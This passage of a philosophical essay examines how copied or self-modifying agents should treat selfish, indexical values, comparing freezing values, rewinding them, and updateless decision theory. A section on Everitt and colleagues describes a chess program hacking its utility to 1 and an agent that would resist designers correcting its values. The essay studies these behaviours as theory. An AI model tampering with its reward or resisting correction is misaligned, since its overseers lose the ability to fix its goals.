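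Neither Wei Dai nor DiGiovanni has an argument that the other must accept. Wei Dai's correction appeals only to someone who already thinks the fifteen-year-old's standpoint matters. DiGiovanni admits that he can't call people wrong for holding, as a basic principle, that decisions should be optimal from an earlier standpoint.

### Preferring a familiar way of deciding

*Where do selfish values come from?* mentions another possible reason not to modify oneself, which is that people may value having a decision theory that "isn't too alien". Wei Dai made a related point when the commenter suggested that the woman in Bomb could adopt new values on the spot, under which only people in her exact situation count. Wei Dai replied that she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and that she might want to think for much longer before committing to this.

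This preference against becoming alien can make the earlier agent reflectively consistent, because the agent then counts the change itself as a loss. If that loss is 3 units, the agent will not modify itself to gain 1 unit in the copying choice. But it will modify itself if the stakes are high enough. If the options were 1,000 units for the chooser or 2,000 for the other copy, the same agent would gain 1,000 units by changing, so it would accept the alien design. The preference protects the agent's values at any stakes only if it outweighs everything else the agent wants, and few people would say that of their habits of choice.

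### Whether paying in advance shows irrationality

In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) questions arguments that fault preferences for leading to a bad pattern of choices across several situations. Such a pattern doesn't show what is wrong with the preferences in any one situation. He thinks an agent can avoid the pattern by adding commitments that its current values already support, without changing those values or its decision theory.

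*coherent care*, a LessWrong essay sympathetic to updateless decision theory, objects to treating each choice in isolation. It describes an agent as a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's organs work together, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. The essay suggests a rough test for such conflict: whether another way of deciding would be better for at least one of the decision-makers involved and worse for none.

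The chooser passes this test, because giving would make it worse off. A and B, in their separate rooms, fail it, because each keeps 1 unit when both could have had 3. But they can fix that by reasoning evidentially, without changing what they want. The two copies also may not belong to one agent with a shared purpose, since their purposes diverge once "me" means a different individual for each. The essay itself allows that an agent may refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging because it wants its utility in the real world.

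An agent's willingness to pay in advance shows that it had a reason to change its successors, not that a successor reasons badly. If the earlier agent foresaw the copying and could easily have modified itself but didn't, it made a mistake by its own standards. If it had no warning or no way to modify itself, it was unlucky, and the chooser is still right to take the 1 unit given what it wants. The vaccine buyer that refuses to pay Omega is harder to excuse as unlucky, because its values never changed and it should pay under both of Meacham's rules.

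The defence also covers only copying that has already happened. A chooser that expects to be copied again is in the earlier agent's position, and if it cares about both of its successors, it will want them to share. It could follow DiGiovanni's advice and commit to a specific policy. Wei Dai pointed out that an agent may not want to, because its future self will have more computing power or be better placed in some other way to work out the best decision. He expects this situation to be common, and thinks an agent in it should, if it can, make itself updateless and give up its indexical values.

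## The case for freezing present values

An agent that expects someone to copy it, and that can rewrite itself first, can only compare possible rewrites by its current values. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai argues that an agent whose concern narrows with each observation would conclude that it can best serve its current values by becoming an agent with a static copy of them. Freezing its values in this way means replacing "me" with a fixed description of the individual that "me" now refers to.

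Suppose program A runs on machine 1 and wants "the reward for me". It freezes this goal as "the reward that arrives at machine 1". The new goal contains no indexical, but A is as selfish as before and would still rather have 10 units for itself than 6 each for itself and B. If someone now copies A onto machine 2, the duplicate will also want the reward to go to machine 1, so it will seem devoted to A instead of itself.

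An agent rewrites itself to freeze its present values only because its successors would otherwise stop serving them. It doesn't need to respect anyone else's values to have this reason.

### The moment of freezing decides the content

Copying changes what "me" picks out, so the result of freezing depends on when the agent does it. In the copying choice, one copy chooses between 1 unit for itself and 2 units for the other:

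| When the agent freezes | What replaces "me" | Value of giving | Value of taking | What the chooser does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copying, caring equally about both successors | Both successors | 2 | 1 | Gives 2 units |
| Before the copying, caring only about the original; the original chooses | The original | 0 | 1 | Takes 1 unit |
| Before the copying, caring only about the original; the duplicate chooses | The original | 2 | 0 | Gives 2 units |
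| After the copying | The chooser | 0 | 1 | Takes 1 unit |

If A and B freeze their values after the copying, they make their rivalry permanent. An engineer who compares their code can at least see the conflict, because one program names machine 1 and the other names machine 2. But freezing also weakens their reason to cooperate. When each could send the other 3 units, they had a reason to do so because they ran the same code. Their code now differs, so A can no longer be certain that B will reason as it does, though B probably will.

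There may also be a period after the copying when neither copy knows which of them will choose. Suppose each already cares only about itself and can bind its later self. If both bind themselves to give, each has a 50% chance of receiving 2 units, or 1 unit on average. If neither does, each has a 50% chance of taking 1 unit, or half a unit on average. An evidential reasoner therefore binds itself to give. A causal reasoner doesn't, because binding itself would leave it with half a unit less on average, whatever the other copy does. Freezing their values doesn't determine what they will do, because both reasoners have the same values.

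A delay of one minute can determine whether an agent helps its twin or competes with it from then on, which is an uncomfortable result. A defender of freezing can answer that every agent's values depend on accidents of its history, and that an agent has no neutral standpoint from which to call one moment arbitrary. This answer is consistent, but it means that freezing can't resolve a conflict that already exists. Because "present" is itself an indexical, agents that all follow the advice "freeze your present values" can end up with permanently opposed goals.

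### What a causal agent turns itself into

Timing matters in the same way when an agent rewrites its decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an agent that uses causal decision theory and will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, and each player can do so afterwards. Before the copying, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each player will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses this chance, neither player rewrites itself later, because each regards the other's decision as outside its influence.

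Soares and Fallenstein say the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and they attribute the change to how causal decision theory evaluates alternatives. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, indexical values are also part of the cause. Suppose that before being copied, the agent had frozen its goal as "the total payoff of both copies". Cooperating would then be worth 4 if the other copy cooperated and 3 if it defected, while defecting would be worth 3 and 2 in the same two cases. A causal reasoner with this goal would cooperate without changing its decision theory. Freezing values doesn't help in the same way in Newcomb's problem, where there is no second copy to care about.

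Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent able to adopt any decision theory at time t will choose to follow, from then on, whatever plan would have been best, judged by what its choice at t could cause. It becomes updateless, but only about what happens after the rewrite. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies this to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor, Omega, examines the rewritten agent, that agent takes one box and gets a million dollars. If Omega examined the original causal agent and worked out what it would become, the rewritten agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Any agents it creates keep the same cutoff at t.

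Suppose Omega read the causal agent's code at 6:59 and the agent rewrites itself at 7:00. The agent reasons that nothing it does at 7:00 can change what Omega predicted from the earlier code, so keeping the exception for earlier predictions seems to gain it $1,000. It reasons this way even though Omega can foresee the exception and leave the box empty.

This reasoning can be expensive. In Soares and Fallenstein's example of retro blackmail, a researcher has an agent's original source code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent would then pay $100 million to deactivate it. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If its original code would lead it to do so, the researcher would see this and not release the virus. But the causal agent treats the researcher's prediction as independent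 of what it does now. If it is certain the researcher predicts that it won't make the change, it will even pay $49 million to avoid making it, because giving in to the blackmail costs $50 million less than suffering the damage.

Soares and Fallenstein consider the cutoff a defect that a causal agent will never repair, because the agent approves of it by its own standards. A chooser that froze its values after the copying also approves of them by its own standards, but its values are easier to defend. The blackmailed agent wants money and ends up with less of it than an agent that would have refused, whereas the chooser loses nothing it cares about by taking.

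### When an agent leaves its values alone

Freezing is useful only if the agent doesn't later change the frozen values. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that can choose at each step both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use next. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can enter a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

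Whether the program enters the command depends on how it evaluates the future. If it uses the utility function it will have at that time, it enters the command, because it expects a perfect score from then on. If it uses its present function but ignores how the change would affect its later moves, it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. If it uses its present function and also foresees how its changed self would play, it does not enter the command, because that self would have no reason to try to win.

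For an agent that evaluates the future in this last way, Everitt and colleagues prove that

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

Here h is the history so far, π₁ is the agent's initial policy, and πₜ is its policy at time t after any modifications. Q₁(h, a) is the expected utility of action a under the agent's original utility function. The agent may modify itself, but its actions remain as good under that function as those its initial policy would have chosen. The proof assumes that the initial policy is optimal and that the agent knows what each modification would do. It covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can lead to.

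This supports freezing, even though a selfish agent would have to reword "the reward for me" to do it. The theorem is about a utility function, which assigns scores to outcomes, and not about the words that describe it. When someone copies A, the words stay the same but the scores change, so A has to change the words to keep the scores. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent's utility function changes as it learns. If the agent judges the future by its present function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It will also resist designers who try to correct its values.

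Their result doesn't cover every selfish agent, because they assume that the agent's beliefs and utility don't depend on which modifications it has made to itself. An agent that wants reward for "this program" may care whether a rewritten version still counts as this program, which would violate the assumption.

The argument also relies on the strong assumption that the agent knows what each modification would do. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that changes which improve an agent's expected performance can reduce its ability to learn from later feedback. For example, once A has frozen its goal, it might stop checking which machine it is on and never discover that it wrote down the wrong number.

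Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask when updateless agents preserve their own properties. They treat an agent as a series of moments, each of which makes one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify it, and a set of properties "tiles" if earlier moments trust later ones in this way. They prove, under three sets of assumptions, that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself:

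| How the agent chooses | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| It picks its whole policy at once | A policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, including the behaviour that any self-modification leads to |
| It picks one response at a time | The same, and if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its individual responses also looks at least as good |
| It picks one response at a time, and knows the rule it follows but not what it will choose | Each modification changes exactly one other response and is worth the same as making that response unforced; the best response to one observation stays best when the agent considers both responses together; the agent doesn't underestimate how good its best choice will be |

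For an agent that picks its whole policy at once, self-modification is never strictly better. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it, and by assumption the two have equal utility. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision, leaving no later decision-maker to trust.

An agent that picks one response at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. The assumptions for the second agent in the table rule out such failures directly, which Demski and colleagues think is too convenient. They prefer the last version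 but say that it still assumes a lot, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

All three proofs use one utility function and one set of starting probabilities for every moment of the agent's existence. They therefore describe agents that have already frozen both, and they don't favour freezing at one time over another. If the assumptions hold, an agent that froze before the copying has no reason to change itself, and neither does one that froze afterwards. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares claim less formally that, as far as they know, their theory is reflectively stable in fair problems. This also doesn't determine what an agent's utility function should contain.

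### Describing one of two duplicates

To freeze its values after the copying, A needs a description that fits itself and nobody else. Suppose A and B wake up in identical rooms. Any general description A writes of its code, memories or surroundings will also fit B. If A freezes its goal as "the reward for whoever fits this description", it will value both copies and give 2 units away, which an agent that cares only about itself would reject.

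More detail helps only if the copies' situations differ and A knows which one is its own. If one room has a 1 on the wall and the other has a 2, A still has to know "I am in room 1" before it can use the numbers. Perry's shopper likewise knew that someone had a torn sack, but not that he was that person.

A could also be wrong about where it is. If it is 90% sure that it is in room 1 and freezes its goal as "the reward for the program in room 1", there is a 10% chance that it will work for B from then on. With the goal "the reward for me", the same error would last only until A discovered which room it was in. Keeping the indexical therefore has an advantage, at least for an agent that is unsure of its location.

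A commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* suggested that an agent could define itself by a past state of its brain, which it can learn about from memory and from accounts of its behaviour. It could also identify itself by its physical location, much as a file offset locates data on its own disk. This still works if someone moves the whole computer.

A physical pointer distinguishes the duplicates, but by itself it doesn't freeze A's value. If someone copies only A's files, the pointer in the new copy refers to the new machine, so the value is still indexical. To freeze it, A has to follow the pointer once, find out that it is on machine 1, and store that address in its goal. An engineer could test whether this had worked by copying the program and checking whether both copies wanted the same outcome. They would if the goal was "the reward for machine 1", but not if it was "the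 reward for this machine". An ordinary address is enough unless the machine's whole surroundings are duplicated too.

### What the pointer means after another copying or a deep rewrite

Suppose A freezes its goal as "the reward for the program on machine 1". Technicians later copy A to machine 3 and wipe machine 1. If A reads its goal literally, it will now work for an empty machine, or for whatever program someone installs there next.

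A could avoid this by writing "the program now on machine 1 and everything that continues from it". If someone then makes two successors, A1 and A2, each will value both. A1 will give up 1 unit so that A2 gets 2, but it won't do the same for B. A could also write a narrower goal that counts only the successor on the original hardware, and A2 would then work for A1.

The goal "the reward for me" may not determine which of these A should choose. If it doesn't, A can't freeze its values without adding to them, and the rule "judge by your present values" doesn't determine what to add. A could leave the decision to a later self that knows more, but then it wouldn't have fully frozen its values.

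A deep rewrite creates a similar problem without any copying, for example if engineers replace A's code piece by piece until none of the original is left. Perrier (2026) notes in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that people settle the identity of ordinary software from outside, using version control, cryptographic checks and institutional records. Perrier asks what is left to settle it when a system can rewrite the tests others use to recognise it as the same system.

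Perrier represents the system's update U, its test for telling things apart D and its self-description R as operators on its possible states. The commutator [U, D] = UD − DU is zero when it makes no difference whether the update or the test comes first. If R combines D only with operators that commute with U, then

[U, R] = Σ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ

for some operators Aⱼ and Bⱼ. An update that interferes with the test will therefore usually interfere with the self-description too, unless the terms happen to cancel. Perrier concludes that such a system generally has an identity only relative to something that an outside frame treats as fixed.

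The algebra shows that a feature preserved by both the update and the test has to meet an extra condition, which most candidates will fail, but it doesn't rule out all stability in the system. A designer can avoid the difficulty by using a test that the agent's updates can't change. For example, A could freeze its goal as "the reward for whichever program the company's registry lists as A". This goal would still have a clear meaning however often A was copied or rewritten, but anyone who could edit the registry could make A work for a different program.

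## The case for rewinding values and caring about every copy

Freezing preserves whatever concern for itself an agent has when it rewrites its goal. Someone who finds that concern hard to justify may want to undo it instead. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai says the AI freezes its values because it judges itself only by its current decision theory, whereas people judge themselves by something he finds mysterious and calls "normativity" or "philosophy". A person whose concern had narrowed with each observation could therefore decide that the change was a mistake and rewind her values to what they were before.

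The agent in the four-room example stopped caring about the other three people after it saw the colour of its room and the number on the wall. It learned where it was, but it learned nothing about the people in the blue rooms, whose pain is as bad as before. If their pain mattered before the agent opened its eyes, it is hard to see why seeing a colour should make it matter less. If the agent undoes the change it made after seeing the number, it cares again about the other person in a red room. If it also undoes the change it made after seeing the colour, it cares about everyone again. Wei Dai notes that values rewound to before the first observation are no longer selfish.

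An agent that simply wants "the reward for me" has not narrowed its concern in this way, because its goal has had the same wording all along. For this agent, rewinding means judging outcomes as if it didn't know who "me" was. It would score each world w by

V(w) = Σ c(i) × U(w, i),

where the sum runs over individuals i and c(i) is the probability it gives to being i. V has no place for a marked individual, so copies that rewind to the same standpoint will agree. Programs A and B, for example, had to choose between 10 units for A, 10 units for B and 6 units each. If each gives itself a 50% chance of being either program, the three outcomes score 5, 5 and 6, and both programs prefer the even split.

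People may never have had the wider concern that rewinding would restore. One commenter under Wei Dai's post suggested that an infant first forms the concept of a person and then learns through conditioning to care about itself and others. On this account, it learns to care about itself faster because it catches other people's feelings only in part. If so, rewinding would give a person values she had never held. Another comment raised the possibility that people's values aren't really selfish, and that people instead act on an unexamined assumption that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Giving up selfishness would then be like correcting a factual error. A reply argued that choosing between these descriptions is partly a moral judgment, so neuroscience alone couldn't settle it.

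Wei Dai drew no conclusion in 2011, and in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he still listed indexical values among the unsolved problems of updateless decision theory (UDT).

### Kosoy's argument from precommitment

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, took a firmer position in the discussion under the 2023 post, arguing that it is always sensible to precommit to caring about one's copies and that an agent that doesn't is to that extent irrational. She compared the conflict between copies in different places to inconsistent time discounting, where an agent disagrees with copies of itself at other times. She allowed that humans may be like this, but thought that rational agents should be able to resolve such disagreements by internal negotiation and become fully coherent.

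The person who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow shows how the negotiation could work. Suppose she gets this offer once a month for a year and values any money she can't have today at 90% of its amount. The $110 is worth $99 to her, so she takes the $100. But she wants her later selves to wait, because she now values their $110 at $99 and their $100 at only $90. A rule of always waiting therefore costs her $1 now and gains her $9 for each later month in which she keeps it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes self-control as this kind of bargaining between successive selves, in which each self follows the rule because breaking it would make the later ones less likely to follow it.

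In the last month there are no later selves to influence, so waiting costs her $1 and gains her nothing. The copy that chooses is in the same position, because the other copy has nothing to offer it in return. If the copies took turns choosing, they could negotiate. Over two rounds, each would get 2 units if both gave and 1 if both took, though the copy that chose last would be tempted to cheat.

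Kosoy's "always" is also too strong for an agent that cares only about the original. That agent would want to make the duplicate care about the original, but would gain nothing by making the original care about the duplicate. Her argument applies to an agent that counts both successors equally, as long as it precommits before the copying.

### A pact between copies who don't know their roles

Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two selfish copies chooses whether to give or take. Before the toss, each copy's expected gain is 1 unit if they make a pact to give, and 0.5 if both will always take.

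A causal reasoner won't commit to giving unilaterally, but the copies can sign a contract that takes effect only if both sign. Signing raises a copy's average from 0.5 to 1 if the other copy signs and makes no difference if it doesn't, so even a causal reasoner has no reason to refuse.

The copies don't need to be completely ignorant of their roles. If a copy has probability r of being the chooser, it expects 2(1 − r) units with the pact and r units without it, so it will sign if r is below 2/3. The other copy's probability is 1 − r, so it will sign if r is above 1/3. At r = 0.6, both will sign. At r = 0.7, the likely chooser would refuse because it would expect 0.6 units with the pact and 0.7 without it.

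Once the coin has landed, keeping the pact leaves the chooser 1 unit worse off, so a selfish updating agent will break the pact unless something enforces it. An agent that has rewound its values will give without enforcement, because even after it knows its role, it scores giving at ½ × 2 = 1 and taking at ½ × 1 = 0.5. It will also give in situations that nobody thought to write into a contract.

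The pact gives a selfish agent a reason to commit itself in advance, but an agent that never had the chance to agree to it can still object that it made no commitment.

### The sealed envelope

Another commenter in the 2023 discussion extended the agent's ignorance to its own goals. In the commenter's example, an agent has just woken up, has observed nothing about the world, and has its utility function in a sealed envelope in front of it. It can open the envelope, or it can first commit to cooperating with every other agent that is ever in this situation and clever enough to see the same choice. The commenter thought such wide cooperation would probably raise total utility, and therefore each agent's expected utility, so the agent should commit before opening the envelope.

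The commenter was responding to a doubt raised by Wei Dai. The agents under discussion used timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, and cooperated with agents like themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Wei Dai pointed out that this isn't the same as caring about one another, since one such agent would attack another if it could do so without bad consequences for itself. In the commenter's version, an agent can kill another in its sleep to steal five dollars, and the victim loses more than the thief gains. An agent that had made the commitment before opening its envelope would leave the sleeper alone.

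This case doesn't really need the envelope, however. Suppose an agent knows that it wants paperclips, but not whether it will be the thief or the sleeper. If the two roles are equally likely, and it would lose more paperclips by being killed than it could buy with five dollars, it will want a ban on such attacks. An agent that wants staples will reason the same way. Ignorance of one's goal matters only when goals and roles are correlated, for example if the paperclip agents are all strong and the staple agents are all weak. An agent that read in its envelope that it wanted paperclips would then know it was strong, and would refuse a ban.

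In that situation the agent at the envelope has a harder problem, because it has to compare goals. Suppose an attack would gain the attacker 2 staples' worth of utility and make the victim lose 3 paperclips' worth. The attack lowers total utility if a staple counts as much as a paperclip, but raises it if a staple counts as much as two. An agent that doesn't know what it wants can't use its own goal to set the exchange rate, so it must already have some standard for weighing one agent's satisfaction against another's.

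### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s to argue for utilitarianism. His impartial observer judges a society as if she had an equal chance of being each person in it, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If she maximises expected utility, she will rank outcomes by

V(w) = (1/n) × Σ U(w, i),

which is the average utility of the n people. This is the formula for rewound values when the agent considers itself equally likely to be anyone.

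A standard objection to Harsanyi is that we have no common scale for different people's utilities. The sealed envelope has the same problem, but it mostly doesn't arise for copies. A and B measure reward with the same code, so it is natural to count 10 units for A as equal to 10 units for B.

Copies waiting for the coin toss don't know their roles, so they can also reach an impartial rule for selfish reasons. Ordinary people lack this motive because Harsanyi's observer is imaginary, and a rich man who knows he is rich may ask why he should care what he would want if he didn't know. After the toss, the chooser knows its role and can ask the same question.

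Not everyone who reasons from such ignorance reaches Harsanyi's formula. John Rawls argued that people choosing a society's basic principles without knowing their own place in it should protect the worst-off rather than rely on probabilities. Suppose one option gives A 14 units and B nothing, and another gives each of them 6. Harsanyi's observer prefers the first because it averages 7 units rather than 6, while someone who considers only the worst-off program prefers the second. In the copying choice, this person would be indifferent, since one copy gets nothing whether the chooser gives or takes. Copies that rewind to the same standpoint can therefore still disagree unless they also share a rule for choosing.

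### How far the argument reaches

The reasons for caring about others differ from group to group, and they become more demanding as the group grows.

| Whom the agent would help | The reason for helping | What the reason requires |
|---|---|---|
| Its future copies | It already cares about both successors | It can bind them before the copying |
| Existing copies, before they know their roles | A pact benefits each of them | Each has a good enough chance of being on the receiving end, and something enforces the pact |
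| Existing copies, after they know their roles | The chooser's rewound values | The chooser accepts the earlier standpoint |
| All agents that reason alike | Its own cooperation makes theirs more likely | It cares about what those agents can affect |
| Everyone | Values rewound to before the first observation | The agent treats itself as equally likely to have been anyone |

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argues for cooperating with all agents that reason alike. He builds on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality", which holds that one should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because this makes the opponent more likely to cooperate. Oesterheld adds that the universe is probably large enough to contain many such agents far beyond our reach, and that taking their values into account makes them more likely to take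 ours into account. He concludes that all the collaborators should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions to get the full gains from trade.

This is close to what rewound values recommend, but the agent arrives at it by bargaining and keeps its original goals. The bargain also depends on the agent caring about what happens elsewhere. Suppose choosers on a million distant planets face the same copying choice. If a chooser here gives, that is evidence that the choosers there give too, but the benefit goes to the other copies on those planets. A chooser that wants only "pleasure for me" gets none of it. Oesterheld's argument therefore provides little reason to give for an agent with the most thoroughly indexical values, unless some distant agent can affect that agent's own welfare.

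Bargaining also leaves out anyone whose choices don't depend on reasoning similar to the agent's. Infants and most animals can't cooperate in return for cooperation. Rewinding to before the first observation would include them, provided it makes sense for an agent to think it could have been one of them. The idea is fairly clear for A and B, which have the same code and could each have been running on the other's machine. It is much less clear what it would mean for A to have been a different program, let alone an animal.

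### Why an agent might refuse to rewind

The chooser's present values don't require her to rewind them or care about every copy, and Wei Dai claims only that a human *could* see the narrowing of values as a mistake. A person who does see it that way already holds the higher-order value that learning who she is shouldn't change what matters. Rewinding then makes her other values consistent with one she has now. If she doesn't hold this higher-order value, the argument gives her no reason to adopt it.

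Many people would hesitate to rewind their values because doing so would remove more than selfishness. A mother loves her own children partly because she learned which children were hers. If she rewound her values to before she learned this, she would care about them no more than about anyone else's. She might try to undo only the changes that favour herself, but "my children" is as indexical as "me", so she would need some other principle for keeping her special concern for them while dropping her special concern for herself.

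Someone willing to rewind has to decide how far back to go. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, "time 0" is the point of view from which an agent decides to go updateless. The paper's example is a game of chicken in which Alice's opponent can predict her policy. If the opponent has already dared, Alice does better by swerving. But if she adopts a policy of daring even then, the opponent will foresee this and swerve, which is Alice's best outcome. She chooses her policy based on what she knows at the start of the game.

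Applied to copies, this definition of time 0 has the same timing problem as freezing. If an agent that counts both successors equally goes updateless before the copying, its successors will share. A selfish copy that first considers the idea after learning that it is the chooser has nothing to undo, because its time 0 comes after that discovery. Setting time 0 before the first observation removes this dependence on when the agent considers the idea. But no agent ever reasons from that standpoint, because an agent with no observations hasn't learned anything to reason about. Its starting beliefs have to come from its designer, evolution or a philosophical principle.

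The agent's starting beliefs, its prior, also determine whom it cares about. Suppose A and B both rewind to a shared prior that gives a 90% chance of being the program on machine 1. If the program on machine 1 is choosing, it scores taking at 0.9 and giving at 0.2, so it takes. If the program on machine 2 is choosing, it scores taking at 0.1 and giving at 1.8, so it gives. The copies now agree because they share a prior, but both favour machine 1. They would be impartial only if that prior gave the two machines equal probability.

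Kosoy and Wei Dai disagreed about a similar issue in the 2023 discussion. Wei Dai said he would find a subjective or arbitrary choice of prior unsatisfying. Kosoy later said that the prior in her theory is clearly subjective, and that agents with a given prior will tend to flourish in the kinds of universe it favours. If the prior is subjective, an agent can't defend rewinding as a way to escape the accidents of its history, since its starting prior may be one of them.

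An equal prior doesn't settle what the agent should want when its choice affects how many copies exist. Suppose it can refuse to be copied and get 10 units, or agree and become two copies that get 6 each. If it ranks outcomes by the average per copy, it will refuse, because 10 is more than 6. If it weights outcomes by the number of copies, as the self-indication assumption does, it will agree, because the total is 12. Wei Dai observes in his 2023 post that updateless decision theory treats such differences in reasoning about one's location as differences in preference, and asks where those preferences are supposed to come from.

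## Whether an updateless agent can have indexical values at all

Rewinding gives copies a shared utility function over worlds. Updateless decision theory assumes a function of this kind from the start. Its U(E) takes a whole history and returns one number, so it has no input for "the reward for me". Wei Dai objected in 2023 that the theory avoids the problem of indexical values rather than solving it, because the form of its utility function assumes that the agent has none. Humans seem to have such values, and he didn't know what they should do about them.

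This form follows because the theory describes an agent as a single algorithm, however many machines run it. The question "which copy am I?" therefore never comes up.

Suppose someone adds the marked individual anyway and writes U(E, i). An updateless agent picks the mapping from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility, but each mapping now has a separate score for each individual. In the copying choice, where the chooser can take 1 unit or give 2 to the other copy, if the rule is to give, the chooser's score is 0 and the other copy's is 2. The theory doesn't specify whose score to maximise. Combining the scores with fixed weights would produce a single number but also remove the indexical.

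The input could instead determine whose utility counts. An agent that receives input X would keep its original beliefs about the world but maximise the utility of whoever received X. Meacham's second rule works this way, which is why it recommends paying in counterfactual mugging but taking the 1 unit in the copying choice. So an agent can be updateless about the world and still have indexical values, a combination that the earlier two-by-two table left open. But such an agent isn't reflectively consistent, because if it cares about both successors before the copying, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that the chooser gives.

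### The left-or-right example

Wei Dai illustrated the difficulty with Bomb, MacAskill's case in which the Left box visibly contains a bomb and taking the Right box costs $100. In the version in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, the chooser is the last person in the universe, and the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases.

A lot depends on what the predictor's simulation of her sees. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, and a real woman who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made one of its rare errors. Her response to the bomb doesn't affect the prediction, so an updateless agent also takes Right. The difficulty arises when the simulation sees a bomb too, because she then can't tell whether she is the real woman or the simulation.

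| Who is choosing | Choice | Value to someone who cares only about "me" | Value to someone who cares only about the real woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation | Left | 0 | 0, because the predictor leaves the box empty |
| The simulation | Right | 0 | −$100 |
| The real woman | Left | Death | Death |
| The real woman | Right | −$100 | −$100 |

Someone who cares only about "me" takes Right, although the simulation is indifferent between Left and Right and only the real woman strongly prefers Right. When both choose Right, the same world is worth 0 to the simulation and −$100 to the real woman, but a function U(w) can assign it only one value.

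An updateless agent that cares about the real woman takes Left. If the policy is to take Left, she dies in one of 10²⁴ cases, and if it is to take Right, she nearly always pays $100. Left is better unless she considers death worse than losing about $10²⁶.

Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares objecting to Left at this point to a gambler complaining after losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The bet was still good when he made it. This is a reasonable defence of judging a policy by its prior odds, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who says that, if she is the simulation, she has no interest in saving another woman $100.

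The new values a commenter proposed for the woman count only people in her exact situation. They take whole worlds as input, so an updateless agent can use them, but they don't by themselves lead her to take Right. Judged from before the prediction, Left is still the better policy, because taking Right makes someone of this kind pay $100 almost every time, while taking Left kills such a person in one in a trillion trillion cases. For her to take Right, she must also judge the policies from a time after she has seen the bomb.

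### Two prices for the same ticket

Armstrong uses a version of Sleeping Beauty to show how much an agent's attitude to its copies matters. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two identical people in separate, identical rooms. Without knowing how the coin landed, each person can buy a ticket that pays £1 if it was tails. They all decide alike because they are identical. What is the most each should pay for a ticket?

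Call the price x. On heads, one person loses x. On tails, two people each gain 1 − x. An agent that adds up the copies' gains values a policy of buying at

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − (3/2)x.

This is positive when x is below 2/3, so the agent will pay up to about 67p. An agent that averages the gains counts the two winners on tails as one:

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x.

It will pay up to 50p.

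Two rival theories of probability also suggest these prices. The self-indication assumption gives tails a probability of 2/3. The self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist, leaves it at 1/2. Armstrong doesn't choose between them. Both of his calculations use the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, and the prices differ because the agents want different things. He calls this approach anthropic decision theory and describes it as updateless decision theory applied to such questions.

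Someone who existed before the toss could do these sums and commit her copies to the result, but in the machine's case nobody existed then. Armstrong therefore assumes that if two problems have the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, however each problem came about. In support, he imagines that Beauty has forgotten everything from before she woke, and someone offers to sell her the memories back while she decides. It seems she shouldn't pay, since the memories wouldn't help her decide.

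The highest price the averaging agent will pay also depends on how many other people it cares about. If it cares about Ω others whom the tickets don't affect, that price in pounds is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which is 50p when Ω is zero, about 65p when Ω is ten, and close to 67p when Ω is very large. So the more people the averaging agent cares about, the closer it comes to acting like the adding agent on the same bet.

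### What selfish copies should pay

Both of these agents care about every copy. To deal with selfish copies, Armstrong names the two possible people Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, one of them is created, chosen at random with equal probability. If it lands tails, both are created. He distinguishes two ways for Beauty to be selfish. If she is *physically* selfish, she cares about one particular body and is indifferent to what happens in a world without it. If she is *psychologically* selfish, she still cares only about herself on tails, but on heads she cares about whoever exists, because that person has exactly her mind.

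| Outcome | Probability | Adds gains | Averages gains | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

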